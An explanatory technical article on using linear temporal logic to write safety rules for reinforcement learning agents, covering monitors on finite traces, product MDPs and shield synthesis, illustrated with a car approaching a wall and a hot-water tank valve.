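# Linear temporal logic safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents

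## What does G(not collision) say about an agent's behaviour?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how a situation develops over time, such as that a condition always holds, eventually holds, or holds until another condition does. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers use LTL to give the agent rules it must not break. For example, a designer can write G(not collision), which means "at every step, no collision". A computer can check the agent's behaviour against this rule, but not against an instruction in English, because the meaning of the English is open to dispute.

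Agents need such rules because they learn what an action does by trying it, and some of the actions they try may do harm. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped experimenting and simply uses what it knows may still choose an unsafe action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) define safe reinforcement learning as learning the best policy while satisfying a temporal logic safety rule, both during learning and in use afterwards.

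### The reinforcement learning loop

Learning proceeds in discrete time steps. At each step the agent observes the current state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward, that scores the step. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each available action.

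The agent does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state and depend only on the current state and action. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid with a southwest wind. From one cell, the action "north" takes the drone one cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into a building.

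A simpler environment is enough for most of what follows. A car is d cells from a wall and has a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it accelerates, holds its speed or brakes, which changes v by at most 1. It then moves v cells towards the wall, using the new speed. If d is now 0 or less, the car has collided, and the run stays in that state forever. A state is a pair (d, v). From (6, 2), for example, braking leads to (5, 1), holding to (4, 2) and accelerating to (3, 3).

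Suppose the designer gives the agent one point per cell travelled and sets γ to 0.9. Starting from (6, 2), the best run that never touches the wall uses speeds 2, 2, 1 and then 0, for a return of 2 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 4.61. The best run overall uses speeds 3, 2 and 3 and ends in the wall, for a return of 3 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 7.23. An agent that learns this task perfectly will crash, because the reward doesn't penalise hitting the wall. The designer needs another way to specify that hitting it is not allowed.

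### Propositions, labels and traces

LTL formulas refer to atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the current state, rather than directly to distances and speeds. Two propositions are enough for the car. The proposition "collision" is true when d is 0 or less, and "fast" is true when v is 3. The labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. It maps (4, 2) to the empty set, (1, 3) to {fast} and (−1, 2) to {collision}.

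As the agent acts, it passes through a sequence of states, which the labelling function turns into a sequence of labels called the trace. Runs A and B start from the same state. In run A, the agent brakes, holds, brakes again and then holds forever. In run B, it holds, accelerates and then brakes too late.

| Position | Run A: state (d, v) | Run A: label | Run B: state (d, v) | Run B: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
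| 0 | (6, 2) | { } | (6, 2) | { } |
| 1 | (5, 1) | { } | (4, 2) | { } |
| 2 | (4, 1) | { } | (1, 3) | {fast} |
| 3 | (4, 0) | { } | (−1, 2) | {collision} |
| 4 and later | (4, 0) | { } | (−1, 2) | {collision} |

An LTL formula can distinguish runs only by the values in the label columns. Two runs with the same trace therefore satisfy the same LTL formulas, even if the agent drove differently in each.

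Someone has to write the labelling function, because LTL does not define it. *Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on richer specification languages for reinforcement learning, observes that engineers must implement this function separately and that earlier work mostly treats it as a black box. In practice the code is often simple. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) built *SpecRLBench*, a set of test environments for agents that follow LTL instructions. For robots that drive around coloured zones, the software compares the robot's position with the zones. For a robot arm, it uses contact information. At each time step the environment returns the set of propositions that are true.

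The choice of propositions still affects which behaviour a formula rules out. The robot arm tasks of Guo and colleagues come in two versions. In one, the proposition "green" concerns only the grippers at the end of the arm. In the other, "grippers_green" and "arm_green" are separate propositions. In the first version, G(not green) restricts only the grippers, so the rest of the arm may sweep through the green region. The formula is exact about its labels, but a label may not capture what people mean by the word.

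### The grammar of LTL and what each operator means

In LTL, every atomic proposition is a formula, and so is the constant "true". If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are "not φ", "φ and ψ", "X φ" (next), and "φ U ψ" (until). Other operators, such as "or" and "implies", are abbreviations. "φ or ψ" stands for "not (not φ and not ψ)", and "φ implies ψ" stands for "(not φ) or ψ".

The meaning of a formula depends on a trace and a position in it. Write the trace as b₀b₁b₂…, where each bᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definitions, which in words are these:

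- A proposition p holds at position i if p belongs to bᵢ.
- not φ holds at i if φ does not hold at i.
- φ and ψ holds at i if both φ and ψ hold at i.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j, where j is i or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Traces are infinite, so the table above ends with a row for "4 and later".

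The two remaining operators are defined using "until". F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ. By the definition of U, it holds at position i if φ holds at i or at some later position, since the other condition, that "true" holds in the meantime, is always met. G φ ("always") is short for not F not φ. F not φ holds at i if φ fails at i or at some later position, so its negation, G φ, holds at i exactly when φ holds at i and at every later position.

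G(not collision) holds at position 0 if no label in the trace contains "collision". Run A satisfies it because all its labels are empty. Run B violates it because b₃ contains "collision", even though the first three labels do not.

At position 2 of run B, the car is one cell from the wall at speed 3. The hardest braking available only slows it to speed 2, so it crashes whatever it does. The label there is still {fast}, and "not collision" holds. The formula rules out the crash but doesn't specify when the crash becomes unavoidable. Enforcing the rule requires working out that moment from how the car moves.

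In run A, the car stops four cells short of the wall and stays there. This satisfies G(not collision), but so would never moving at all, because the formula only rules out collisions. The goal of reaching a destination has to be expressed in the reward or in another formula.

### How small edits change the rule

Formulas that look alike can differ widely in what they permit. The table applies four of them to the two runs.

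| Formula | Meaning | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(not collision) | No position has a collision | True | False |
| F(not collision) | At least one position has no collision | True | True |
| G F(not collision) | Collision-free positions never stop recurring | True | False |
| G(fast implies X not fast) | Top speed never lasts for two steps in a row | True | True |

Replacing G with F makes the rule nearly worthless. Run B satisfies F(not collision) at position 0, before the car has done anything, even though the car crashes three steps later.

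G F p requires that, at every position, p holds then or at some later time, which is equivalent to p holding infinitely often. Run B fails G F(not collision) only because the example freezes the car after a crash. If the simulator instead returned the car to its starting place after each crash, the agent could drive into the wall every few steps forever and still satisfy the formula. Reversing the two operators gives F G p, which requires p to hold at every position from some point on.

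G(p implies X q) requires that whenever p holds, q holds one step later. Run A satisfies the version in the table because the car is never fast, so the condition never applies. Run B satisfies it because the car is fast at position 2 but not at position 3, even though it is in the wall at position 3. Each formula covers only what is written in it, so a designer who cares about both speed limits and collisions must write a formula for each.

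Alshiekh and colleagues build up a formula of this kind piece by piece, which is a good way to read an unfamiliar one. The formula r holds if r is in the first label, and X g holds if g is in the second. Then (r or X g) holds if at least one of these is true. G requires this at every position, so G(r or X g) holds if, for every i, r is in bᵢ or g is in bᵢ₊₁. Replacing r with "not p" and g with q gives G(p implies X q).

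### Rules that depend on the past

G(not collision) is an invariant. It imposes the same test on every state, and one look at a state is enough to apply the test. Many of the rules that engineers need are not like this. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second, and flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. The agent controls the valve and learns to save energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and whenever it opens or closes the valve it must keep the new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With one time step per second, the rule is:

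G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
and G((open and X close) implies (X X close and X X X close))
and G((close and X open) implies (X X open and X X X open))

The first line contains two invariants. The last line covers opening. Its condition, "close and X open", picks out any position i at which the valve is closed and is about to be open at i + 1. The conclusion then requires it to be open at i + 2 and i + 3 too, which makes three seconds in all. The sequence close, open, open, close breaks the rule, because the condition holds at position 0 and the valve is closed at position 3. The sequence close, open, open, open, close does not. The third conjunct does the same for closing. ("Open" and "close" are actions rather than features of the tank, so the trace in this example records the agent's actions as well as the water level.)

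Whether the agent may close the valve now depends on how long ago the valve opened, which cannot be determined from the current water level and valve setting. In their lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan call such constraints non-Markovian and note that most methods for provably safe learning evaluate an action using only the current state. They add that the rule can conflict with the reward here, since closing the valve early may well save energy.

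A designer might miss that the formula's three-second requirement applies only after a change of setting. A valve that is open at position 0 may close at position 1, because the trace records no earlier opening. An engineer who wants to prevent this has to add another clause.

The designer must also write any deadline into the formula. Vardi's history of the field, *From Church and Prior to PSL* (2008), gives the example G(request implies F grant), which means that every request is followed, at once or later, by a grant. This sets no time limit, so no finite wait can prove that the rule has been broken. If the designer wants an answer within two steps, the formula becomes G(request implies (grant or X grant or X X grant)), and a breach can be detected as soon as the two steps have passed without a grant. A rule is a safety property if every breach of it can be detected after finitely many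 steps. G(not collision) and the whole water tank rule are both safety properties.

Current test suites mix the two sorts. For example, Guo and colleagues use the formula (G F blue) and G(blue implies F green) and G(not (yellow or magenta)) for a robot moving among coloured zones. The robot must return to blue repeatedly, must reach green at some point after each visit to blue, and must never enter yellow or magenta. Only the last part has the form of G(not collision). A robot that stood still outside the coloured zones would satisfy that part but not the whole formula.

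"Until" can express a temporary prohibition, as in another of their formulas, (not green) U ((blue or magenta) and ((not green) U yellow)). The robot must stay out of green until it reaches blue or magenta, and from there until it reaches yellow. After that, green is permitted. Because φ U ψ requires ψ to become true eventually, a robot that avoids green forever but never reaches yellow violates the formula.

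### Where the logic came from

LTL began as a tool for proving that computer programs are correct. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that the classical approach dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop. An operating system normally keeps running, so its correctness depends on how it behaves as it runs. Pnueli reduced the main notions of correctness to two, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout a run, for example that the program never divides by zero, or that two programs are never both inside a section that only one may enter. Eventuality means that one situation is always followed by another, as when a system grants every request. To express these, Pnueli adapted the operators F and G from tense logic. Vardi (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, recounts that the philosopher Arthur Prior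 had developed tense logic in the 1950s out of an interest in free will and foreknowledge. Vardi also notes that "next" and "until" were added to LTL later. The logic needed little change to apply to learning agents. Pnueli's general model was a set of states with a relation between each state and its possible successors, and the paper lists "robot driving programs" among the things it covers.

### From a single run to a policy, and from a rule to a reward

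A formula is true or false of a single trace, but a policy in an uncertain environment can produce many traces. In program verification, a system satisfies a formula if all its traces do. In reinforcement learning, it is common to use the probability that a run satisfies the formula instead. Suppose the car's brakes fail to respond one time in ten, leaving the speed unchanged, and the agent brakes at every step from (2, 1). The car hits the wall only if the brakes fail twice in a row, which has probability 0.01. The policy therefore violates G(not collision) under the verification definition, because one possible trace contains a collision, but it satisfies the formula with probability 0.99. The designer has to decide whether that probability is high enough.

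Either way, a run satisfies G(not collision) or violates it, whereas a return adds up scores, so a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. Suppose the earlier reward of one point per cell also includes a penalty for hitting the wall. With a penalty of 3, the best crashing run is still ahead, at 4.80 against 4.61. With a penalty of 4, it falls behind, at 3.99. It violates the formula in both cases. Discounting also makes distant crashes matter less to the return. At γ = 0.9, a crash fifty steps away carries about 0.5% of its full penalty, but it violates G(not collision) just as a crash at the next step does. Tuning the reward cannot always remove such differences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward function (one that depends only on the latest step) can express. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms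 in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It finds that LTL can express rankings that discounted Markov rewards cannot, and vice versa.

The second half of that result explains why designers seldom replace the reward with a formula. The parked car and the car that drives smoothly to within a cell of the wall are equally good under G(not collision) alone. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore keep both the reward and the formula, and state the task as a constrained problem, which is to find a policy with the highest expected return among all those that satisfy the formula with probability at least 1 − p. The designer chooses p. The car with the unreliable brakes is just acceptable at p = 0.01 but not at p = 0.001.

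## How does a monitor judge the rule from a finite trace?

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but an observer sees only finitely many of an agent's steps. After three labels of run B, the observed trace is { }, { }, {fast}, and the definitions of G and F don't determine whether a formula is true of a trace that stops there. A monitor is a small automaton that reads the trace one label at a time and outputs a verdict after each. Its designer must first define what a verdict on an unfinished trace means.

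### Bad prefixes, safety and liveness

A bad prefix of a formula is a finite trace after which the formula is false, whatever labels follow. The bad prefixes of G(not collision) are the finite traces with "collision" in at least one label, and the first four labels of run B form one. Any extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so a run's shortest bad prefix ends at the step where the violation happened. A good prefix is a finite trace after which the formula is true, whatever labels follow.

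A formula is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) describe a safety property as saying that some "bad thing" never happens. The bad thing must be impossible to remedy and must happen at an identifiable point. The definition places no other restriction on it, so it may be a single state, such as a collision, or a pattern over several steps, such as a valve closing too soon.

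A liveness property is one that no finite trace can rule out, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. F goal is an example, since a robot that has wandered for a million steps may still reach the goal on the next one.

Many formulas express neither a safety property nor a liveness property, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. For a property P, they take the smallest safety property S that contains P and pair it with the liveness property "P holds or S fails". A trace has both exactly when it has P. The formula (not green) U yellow splits into "no green before yellow" and "yellow eventually". A robot that enters green before yellow produces a bad prefix. A robot that avoids both colours forever also violates the formula, but an observer could never prove this from a finite trace.

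Safety properties differ in how much of the past a monitor must remember to recognise a bad prefix. An invariant such as G(not collision) requires no memory, but the water tank's valve rule requires remembering the valve settings from the previous three seconds.

### Three verdicts instead of two

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give LTL formulas a meaning on unfinished traces by adding a third truth value. Given a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is:

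- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- inconclusive, otherwise.

The verdict "true" corresponds to a good prefix and "false" to a bad one. In C++ programs, for example, a thread (a part of the program that runs alongside others) may start before the program has finished initialising. The rule (not spawn) U init forbids this. If "spawn" comes first, the verdict is false, and if "init" comes first, it is true. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive. With only two truth values, the monitor would have to count the waiting period as either success or failure.

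For G(not collision), a monitor can output "false" but never "true". Any finite trace without a collision, however long, can be continued with empty labels forever, which satisfies the formula, or with {collision}, which violates it, so the verdict is inconclusive. A designer who wants a positive verdict has to limit the number of steps the rule covers. For example, the monitor can output "true" for "no collision at positions 0 to 99" once it has read 100 labels without a collision.

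The continuations in the definition include every possible sequence of labels, even those the environment could never produce. At position 2 of run B, the crash is already unavoidable, but the verdict is still inconclusive because the definition allows { } as the next label. A monitor of this kind contains no information about how cars move. Bauer and colleagues point out an advantage of this approach, which is that the monitor also works on black-box systems for which nobody has a model.

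A formula's verdict does not always follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before any label has arrived, "F a" and "F not a" are both inconclusive, yet "(F a) or (F not a)" is already true, since the first label must either contain a or lack it. "(F b) or (F not c)" also has two inconclusive parts, but it is itself inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues concluded that the three-valued logic could not be defined piece by piece, as ordinary LTL is. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) showed that it can be. The paper assigns each formula two sets of traces, those that settle it as true and those that settle it as false, and builds the sets for a compound formula from the sets for its parts. It also proves that these sets carry the same information as the formula's ordinary infinite-trace meaning. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL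 has checked the proofs. A designer can therefore write and reason about a rule in standard LTL and monitor it with three verdicts.

### Rules that no monitor can decide

For some formulas, the verdict always remains inconclusive. G F p requires p to hold infinitely often, and any finite trace has infinite continuations that satisfy this and others that do not. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, so a monitor can stop once it has read an ugly prefix. They call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, which is true of all safety properties.

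Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, compare this definition with several others and arrange them in a hierarchy. The weakest useful requirement is that at least one finite trace leads to a verdict. "(G F a) or X b" meets it, because the formula is true if b is in the second label. If b is missing there, only G F a is left, and the monitor can never reach a verdict. The strongest requirement is that every infinite trace leads to a verdict after finitely many steps. G(not collision) falls between these two. A collision always remains possible, so a verdict does too, but a trace without collisions never gets one. G(request implies F grant) fails even the weakest requirement. Adding a deadline to the grant, as in the previous section, turns the formula into a safety property and so makes it monitorable.

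Rules that a monitor can never decide from a finite trace are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable LTL formulas from a published survey of patterns that engineers write, and built a monitor for each. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and always output "inconclusive".

If a monitor for a safety property outputs "inconclusive" forever, the trace satisfies the property, since a violation would have shown up at some point. This is not true of monitorable formulas in general. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((p or q) U r) or G p. The monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever both on a trace with p at every step, which satisfies the formula, and on a trace with only q at every step, which violates it.

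### When the trace really is finished

Another approach treats the finite trace as complete. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) explains that LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, has the same syntax as LTL, but its formulas are true or false of finite sequences. G φ then means that φ holds at every position in the trace, and F φ means that φ holds at some position in it. A 500-step episode without a collision satisfies G(not collision) in LTLf, whereas the three-valued verdict on the same 500 labels is inconclusive.

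LTLf is the right choice if the episode has a real end, as when a robot arm finishes its task and shuts down, but not if only the observation has ended, as when a simulator cuts an episode off at a time limit or an engineer inspects the log of an agent that is still running. Amjad and colleagues make the same distinction between completed and partial traces. For G(not collision), both readings output "false" as soon as a collision occurs, so the choice mainly affects what the absence of a violation means. An LTLf verdict of "true" applies only to the completed episode.

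For the valve rule, the two readings can disagree about whether there has been a violation. Suppose an episode has two steps, close and then open. The valve has just opened, so the rule requires it to be open at positions 2 and 3, but those positions do not exist. The usual "next" of finite-trace logic is strong, so X φ is false at the last position and the episode counts as a violation, although the agent did nothing wrong. With a weak "next", which is true at the last position, the episode does not count as a violation. The three-valued verdict is inconclusive.

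Formulas that nest G and F are harder to judge from a finite trace. Amjad and colleagues consider a light that flashes on and off without fail, and the formula G F on. Over a finite trace, the formula holds exactly when the light is on at the last step, so the answer depends on when the observer stopped looking.

Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, found neither approach satisfactory for G(request implies F grant). They compare two traces of seven steps:

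| Trace | Steps with a request | Steps with a grant | Finite-trace verdict | Three-valued verdict | Their prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4 | 3 | Violated | Inconclusive | Probably violated |
| Second | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6 | Violated | Inconclusive | Probably satisfied |

In the first trace, a request has already waited longer than any earlier grant took. In the second, every grant came two steps after its request, and the trace ended before the last request could receive one. The method counts the steps that past obligations needed and compares them with the age of any that are still open. This gives an engineer a reason to look at the first trace, but it is a forecast from past behaviour and can't prove what will happen. A monitor doesn't need the forecast for a safety rule such as G(not collision), because any violation is certain when it occurs.

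### Building the automaton

One way to construct a monitor is to ask, after each label, what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. This technique is called formula progression. If the first label lacks "collision", then what remains of G(not collision) is G(not collision) again. If the label contains "collision", what remains is "false", and it stays "false" forever. Only two different remainders can arise, so the monitor needs two states:

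| State | Label without "collision" | Label with "collision" |
|---|---|---|
| OK | OK | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor starts in OK. On run B, it reads { }, { } and {fast} and stays in OK each time, with the verdict "inconclusive". It then reads {collision} at position 3, moves to Violated and outputs "false". On run A, it stays in OK forever.

The valve rule puts more requirements on the rest of the trace. After the labels "close" and "open", the rest must satisfy the rule itself and begin with two more steps of "open". The monitor therefore has to store the current setting and how many more steps the agent must keep it. This takes eight states, including one for the start, when there is no earlier setting to compare with.

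| State | Reads "open" | Reads "close" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Open, free | Closed, free |
| Open, free | Open, free | Closed, 2 to go |
| Open, 2 to go | Open, 1 to go | Violated |
| Open, 1 to go | Open, free | Violated |
| Closed, free | Open, 2 to go | Closed, free |
| Closed, 2 to go | Violated | Closed, 1 to go |
| Closed, 1 to go | Violated | Closed, free |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

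The next table follows the monitor through six seconds of operation.

| Position | Setting | State after reading it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close | Closed, free | Inconclusive |
| 1 | open | Open, 2 to go | Inconclusive |
| 2 | open | Open, 1 to go | Inconclusive |
| 3 | open | Open, free | Inconclusive |
| 4 | close | Closed, 2 to go | Inconclusive |
| 5 | open | Violated | False |

The valve setting is "open" at positions 1, 2 and 3, but the valve may close only after position 3. The setting alone does not show this difference, so the monitor's state records it. The tank's two invariants on the water level need no extra states, because a level outside the limits sends the monitor to Violated from any state.

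Papers mark either the violating states or the safe states of such automata. *RECREG* (2026) uses an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so a trace violates the rule if it reaches an accepting state. Alshiekh and colleagues mark the safe states instead, and a trace satisfies the rule if the automaton never leaves them. Both conventions fit the tables above.

### How large monitors get

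Software can build the monitor from any LTL formula. The method of Bauer and colleagues starts with two Büchi automata (automata that read infinite traces), one for the formula and one for its negation. It removes every state from which the automaton cannot accept any continuation. The verdict is "false" if a finite trace can reach none of the remaining states in the formula's automaton, and "true" if it can reach none in the negation's automaton. The method then makes both automata deterministic, combines them and merges equivalent states. This produces the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula, which reports a violation at the earliest possible label.

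Translating the formula into a Büchi automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making the automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. The number of states in the monitor can therefore be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and no construction of a single deterministic monitor can avoid this for all formulas.

The number of states a monitor needs depends on what it has to store about the past. Checking that a valve keeps each setting for k seconds takes 2k + 2 states, or eight for k = 3. Requiring a grant within k steps of each request takes k + 2 states, because the monitor only has to track the oldest open request. Requiring q exactly k steps after each p takes many more, because the monitor must store which of the last k steps had p. This takes 2ᵏ states plus one for violations, which is more than a million for k = 20.

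For the survey formulas, Bauer and colleagues found that the 54 monitors that could reach a verdict had about as many states as their formulas had symbols, far fewer than in the worst case. If a monitor grows too large, the software can skip the step that makes the automata deterministic and instead track the set of states each automaton could be in. This saves memory but requires more work per label.

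How a designer phrases the rule can also matter. G((not collision) or F false) means the same as G(not collision), because "F false" can never hold, and the construction of Bauer and colleagues gives the same two-state monitor for both. Some other tools look for prefixes that explain the violation in terms of the formula's own parts. For the first formula, they would never find such a prefix, even after a crash.

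### The product MDP

An agent that observes only the water level and the valve cannot tell whether it may close the valve. It can tell if it also observes the monitor's state, because closing is allowed in "Open, free" and forbidden in "Open, 2 to go".

The standard remedy is to add the monitor's state to the agent's. The product MDP has states (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q a state of the monitor. Write P for the environment's transition probabilities, L for the labelling function and δ for the monitor's transition table. *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots* (2012) defines the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a as

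P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment moves as it would without the monitor, which then reads the label of the new state. The monitor adds no randomness, because its current state and the label determine its next state. For the valve rule, the monitor must also read the agent's action, so Alshiekh and colleagues use automata that read pairs of a label and an action.

The marked states are those in which q is Violated. A run breaks the rule exactly when it reaches one of them, so the rule "keep each new setting for three seconds" becomes "never enter a marked state". The original rule depends on history, but the new one is an invariant of the product, so a policy that depends only on (s, q) can obey it.

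For the car with unreliable brakes, two brake failures in a row lead from ((2, 1), OK) through ((1, 1), OK) to ((0, 1), Violated). The probability of reaching a marked state is therefore 0.01, the same as the violation probability computed earlier. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this equivalence in their proofs, and *RECREG* defines the safety probability of a policy as the chance that the automaton never accepts.

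The product also records past violations, which the environment's state may not show. If the simulator returns the car to (6, 2) after each crash, the car's state no longer shows that it crashed, but the monitor remains in Violated.

A learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to use the product. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) points out that the product exists even if its probabilities are unknown. The training software runs the monitor next to the environment, updates q after each step and passes the pair (s, q) to the agent. The product has a larger state space than the environment alone. Combining a 100-state tank model with the eight-state monitor produces up to 800 product states, and each additional rule with its own monitor multiplies the number again.

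### Reporting a violation and preventing one

*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) describes how a monitor can run online, while the agent acts, or offline, on a recorded log. In both cases it only reports a verdict. In run B, it outputs "false" at position 3, when the car has already hit the wall, and no monitor that sees only the labels could output "false" earlier.

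Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, separates this passive role from two active ones. In runtime adaptation, the software reacts after detecting bad behaviour, for example to limit the damage or prevent a repeat. In runtime enforcement, a component called an enforcer sits between the system and its surroundings and changes the system's actions before a violation occurs. Cassar cites the standard requirements that an enforcer be sound, meaning it always enforces the rule, and transparent, meaning it leaves a well-behaved system alone.

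During training, the automaton's verdicts can supply a cost that the agent learns to keep low. The same automaton can also form part of a shield, which is an enforcer for a learning agent. To save the car in run B, the shield would have to intervene by position 1, where the car is at (4, 2) and the agent is about to accelerate. The labels up to then are all empty, so the shield also needs a model of how the car moves.

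## How does a shield stop the agent before a collision becomes unavoidable?

A shield that blocked only actions that cause an immediate collision would act too late. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is at (6, 2), six cells from the wall at speed 2, and the agent accelerates. The car moves to (3, 3) without a collision, so this shield permits the move. At (3, 3), accelerating and holding both end in the wall, so the shield leaves only braking, which leads to (1, 2). From there even braking moves the car one more cell, into the wall, so no safe action is left. The shield should have blocked the acceleration at (6, 2), two steps earlier.

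To stop the agent in time, the shield needs the set of states from which the agent can still keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. Researchers call this set the winning region.

### Working backwards from the wall

If the car brakes as hard as it can from speed v, it travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops. It has to stop with at least one cell to spare, so the winning region consists of the states with

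d ≥ 1 + v(v − 1)/2.

At speed 0 or 1 the car needs one cell, at speed 2 it needs two, and at speed 3 it needs four.

Most environments have no such formula, but a backward search works for any finite model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the procedure. It starts with the set of unsafe states, which for the car are those with d at 0 or less. Each round then adds every state in which no action is sure to avoid the set. For the car, round one adds (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), where even braking hits the wall. Round two adds (3, 3), because braking there leads to (1, 2) and the other actions lead into the wall. Round three adds nothing, so the search stops. In these four states the car has not crashed yet, but a crash is unavoidable. The search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the model.

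The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region. An action that sets the speed to w leaves the car d − w cells from the wall, and that distance must be at least 1 + w(w − 1)/2. The shield can therefore look up each action in a short table:

| Speed after the action | Distance needed before the action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 |

At (5, 2), the shield blocks acceleration two steps before a collision would happen. Accelerating to speed 3 requires seven cells, and the car has only five. The car would move to (2, 3), where even braking would carry it two cells and into the wall. The shield still permits holding, which leads to (3, 2), and braking, which leads to (4, 1). It also blocks the fatal acceleration at (4, 2) in run B. At (7, 2), it lets the agent accelerate to top speed because the car can then brake from (4, 3) through (2, 2) and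 (1, 1) to a stop at (1, 0).

### Shields for hardware

Shielding comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of designs too complex to verify as a whole. Their shield is a small extra component that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects the outputs. It must be sound and transparent, like the enforcers in the previous section, and any correction must be as small as possible. Bloem and colleagues call soundness "correctness" and the other two requirements "minimum interference".

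One of the researchers' examples is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The lights for the two roads may never both be green, must both be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must both be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The researchers planted a bug that, in rare cases, made the controller switch green straight from the farm road to the highway. When this happened, the shield held both lights at red for one step and then passed on the controller's outputs unchanged.

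The shield steps in when the design leaves the winning region, the set of states from which safety can still be guaranteed, so it acts before the design reaches an unsafe state. Some earlier enforcement techniques halted the program when it broke a rule, or delayed its actions until they were known to be safe. Neither approach works for a circuit that must produce an output at every tick, or for a moving car.

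After correcting an output, the hardware shield has to infer which permitted output was intended so that it can keep following the design. Bloem and colleagues' method tracks all the possibilities at once, which can make the number of states grow exponentially. They tried to build shields for nine sets of properties of a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. Six took between 0.1 and 242 seconds, and the other three attempts ran for more than an hour. The version for learning agents doesn't need to infer the intended output, because the agent observes the state that the corrected action produced and continues from there.

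### Building a shield for a learning agent

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. Their algorithm takes a rule and a simplified model of the environment and runs once, before training starts. The hot water tank example illustrates each step.

1. **Turn the rule into an automaton.** This is the monitor of the previous section. For the tank it has six safe states, since this version has no separate start state.
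2. **Write an abstraction of the environment.** The abstraction is a second automaton, which describes what the environment might do. For the tank it has 100 states, one per litre. With the valve closed, the level may stay the same or fall by up to one litre per second. With the valve open, it may stay the same or rise by up to two. The abstraction leaves out the heater and its energy use, since the rule does not depend on them.
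3. **Combine the two into a safety game.** A state of the game is a pair, with one state from each automaton. At each step the environment, treated as an opponent, picks any label that the abstraction allows, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the rule's automaton leaves its safe states. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the agent wins. The tank's game has 602 states, which are the 6 × 100 pairs plus one state for "lost" and one for "won".
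4. **Compute the winning region W.** The backward search marks a state as lost if the environment can pick a label to which every answer leads to a lost state. Most of the 602 states turn out to be winning.
5. **Read off the permitted actions.** In game state g with label l, the shield permits every action a for which the next state δ(g, l, a) is in W.

The finished shield never lets the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in if nobody draws any water, and the automaton treats any level above 99 litres as a violation. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds and the tank may lose 3 litres in that time. The limits of 93 and 4 litres follow from the three-second requirement and the flow rates;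 nobody wrote them into the rule.

### Why the shield is correct, and how little it blocks

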